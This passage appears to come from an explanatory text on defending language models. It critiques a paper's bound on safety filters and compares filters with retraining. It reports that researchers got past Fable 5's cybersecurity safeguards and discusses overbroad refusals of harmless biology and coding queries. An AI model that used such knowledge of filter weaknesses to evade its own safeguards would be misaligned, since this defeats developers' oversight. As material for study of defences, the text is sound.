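The last column is derived from the others. With the safety rewriter, only 10 filled cells were safe, so at most 10 of the 269 cells can have become safe, and at least 259 were empty. An empty cell might mean that the filter worked, that it changed prompts so much that they landed elsewhere on the grid, or that the search didn't reach the cell this time. The 27.3% figure is therefore not good evidence either that the rewriter repaired most weak regions or that it failed. Repeating the search without a filter would show how many cells become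 empty by chance.

Munshi and colleagues support their claim with a mathematical bound. Let f(x) be the harm score for prompt x, D(x) the prompt after filtering, and τ = 0.5 the threshold for a vulnerable cell. Suppose that f changes by at most L per unit of distance between prompts, that D stretches distances by at most a factor of K, and that D leaves every safe prompt unchanged. A prompt close to a safe one must then stay fairly close to it after filtering, so its score can't fall far below the threshold:

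f(D(x)) ≥ τ − L · K · (distance from x to the nearest safe prompt)

They report no violations of this bound, but with their own estimates, violations were almost impossible. L is 6.75 and K is between 13.14 and 22.95, so L·K is between about 89 and 155. The right-hand side turns negative once the distance exceeds 0.5/(L·K), which is between about 0.003 and 0.006. A harm score is never below zero, so beyond that distance the bound holds whatever the filter does. On the grid, where each cell is 0.04 wide, that distance is at most about a seventh of a cell.

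Even at shorter distances, the bound allows scores just below 0.5, which would count as safe. A separate condition in the paper does guarantee that a weak region survives:

G > ℓ · (K + 1)

Here G, estimated at 0.375, is how far the region's lowest score is above the threshold, and ℓ is how fast the harm score changes along the path the filter moves a prompt. The condition holds only if ℓ is below about 0.016 to 0.027, depending on the filter. This limit is hundreds of times smaller than the estimate for L.

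The assumptions also exclude the most common defences. A detector that blocks prompts jumps suddenly at its threshold, so it is not continuous as the argument requires. Munshi and colleagues acknowledge that a filter may be able to remove a weak region if it breaks continuity or interferes with safe prompts, and they leave output filters as an open question. Retraining changes f itself, so the argument doesn't apply to it either. Their result is a reason to doubt filters that gently rewrite prompts, but not detectors in general.

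### Filter or retrain?

A filter leaves the model's answers to unflagged inputs unchanged, whereas adversarial training can lower accuracy on clean inputs. But a filter has to run on every request, while retraining is done only once per repair. A filter also works only while the developer controls access, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filter. Changes made by retraining stay in the weights unless someone trains them away.

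Filters are usually faster to change. By 12 June 2026, Amazon researchers had reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. On 30 June, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. Changing a filter this quickly may leave less time for adaptive testing. Anthropic said in a February 2026 risk report that it generally runs a dedicated bug bounty before deploying significant changes to its classifiers.

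Reducing false alarms took longer. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so in this field its detector worked much like a routing rule. It sent these queries to a less capable model because the danger came from what Fable 5 could do, whereas the bank sends difficult cheques to a more capable reader. Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the rules and retraining the classifier. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported about 85% fewer diversions of biology-related queries afterwards. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the less capable model.

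A low average false-alarm rate can hide a much higher rate for some users. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic, but a biologist would have encountered them constantly. Cunningham and colleagues also found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the ordinary classifiers did. An overall false-alarm rate of about 0.05% could combine a rate of 1% for a group that sends 2% of the harmless queries with a rate of 0.03% for everyone else.

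Retraining can also make refusals less equal, because a model that learns to refuse attacks on one topic may start refusing harmless questions about it. A developer can check either repair by measuring refusals of harmless inputs for each user group and each topic. With a filter, the developer can then adjust the threshold or rules for the affected group without retraining the main model, but a looser threshold also makes it easier for attackers to get through by imitating that group.
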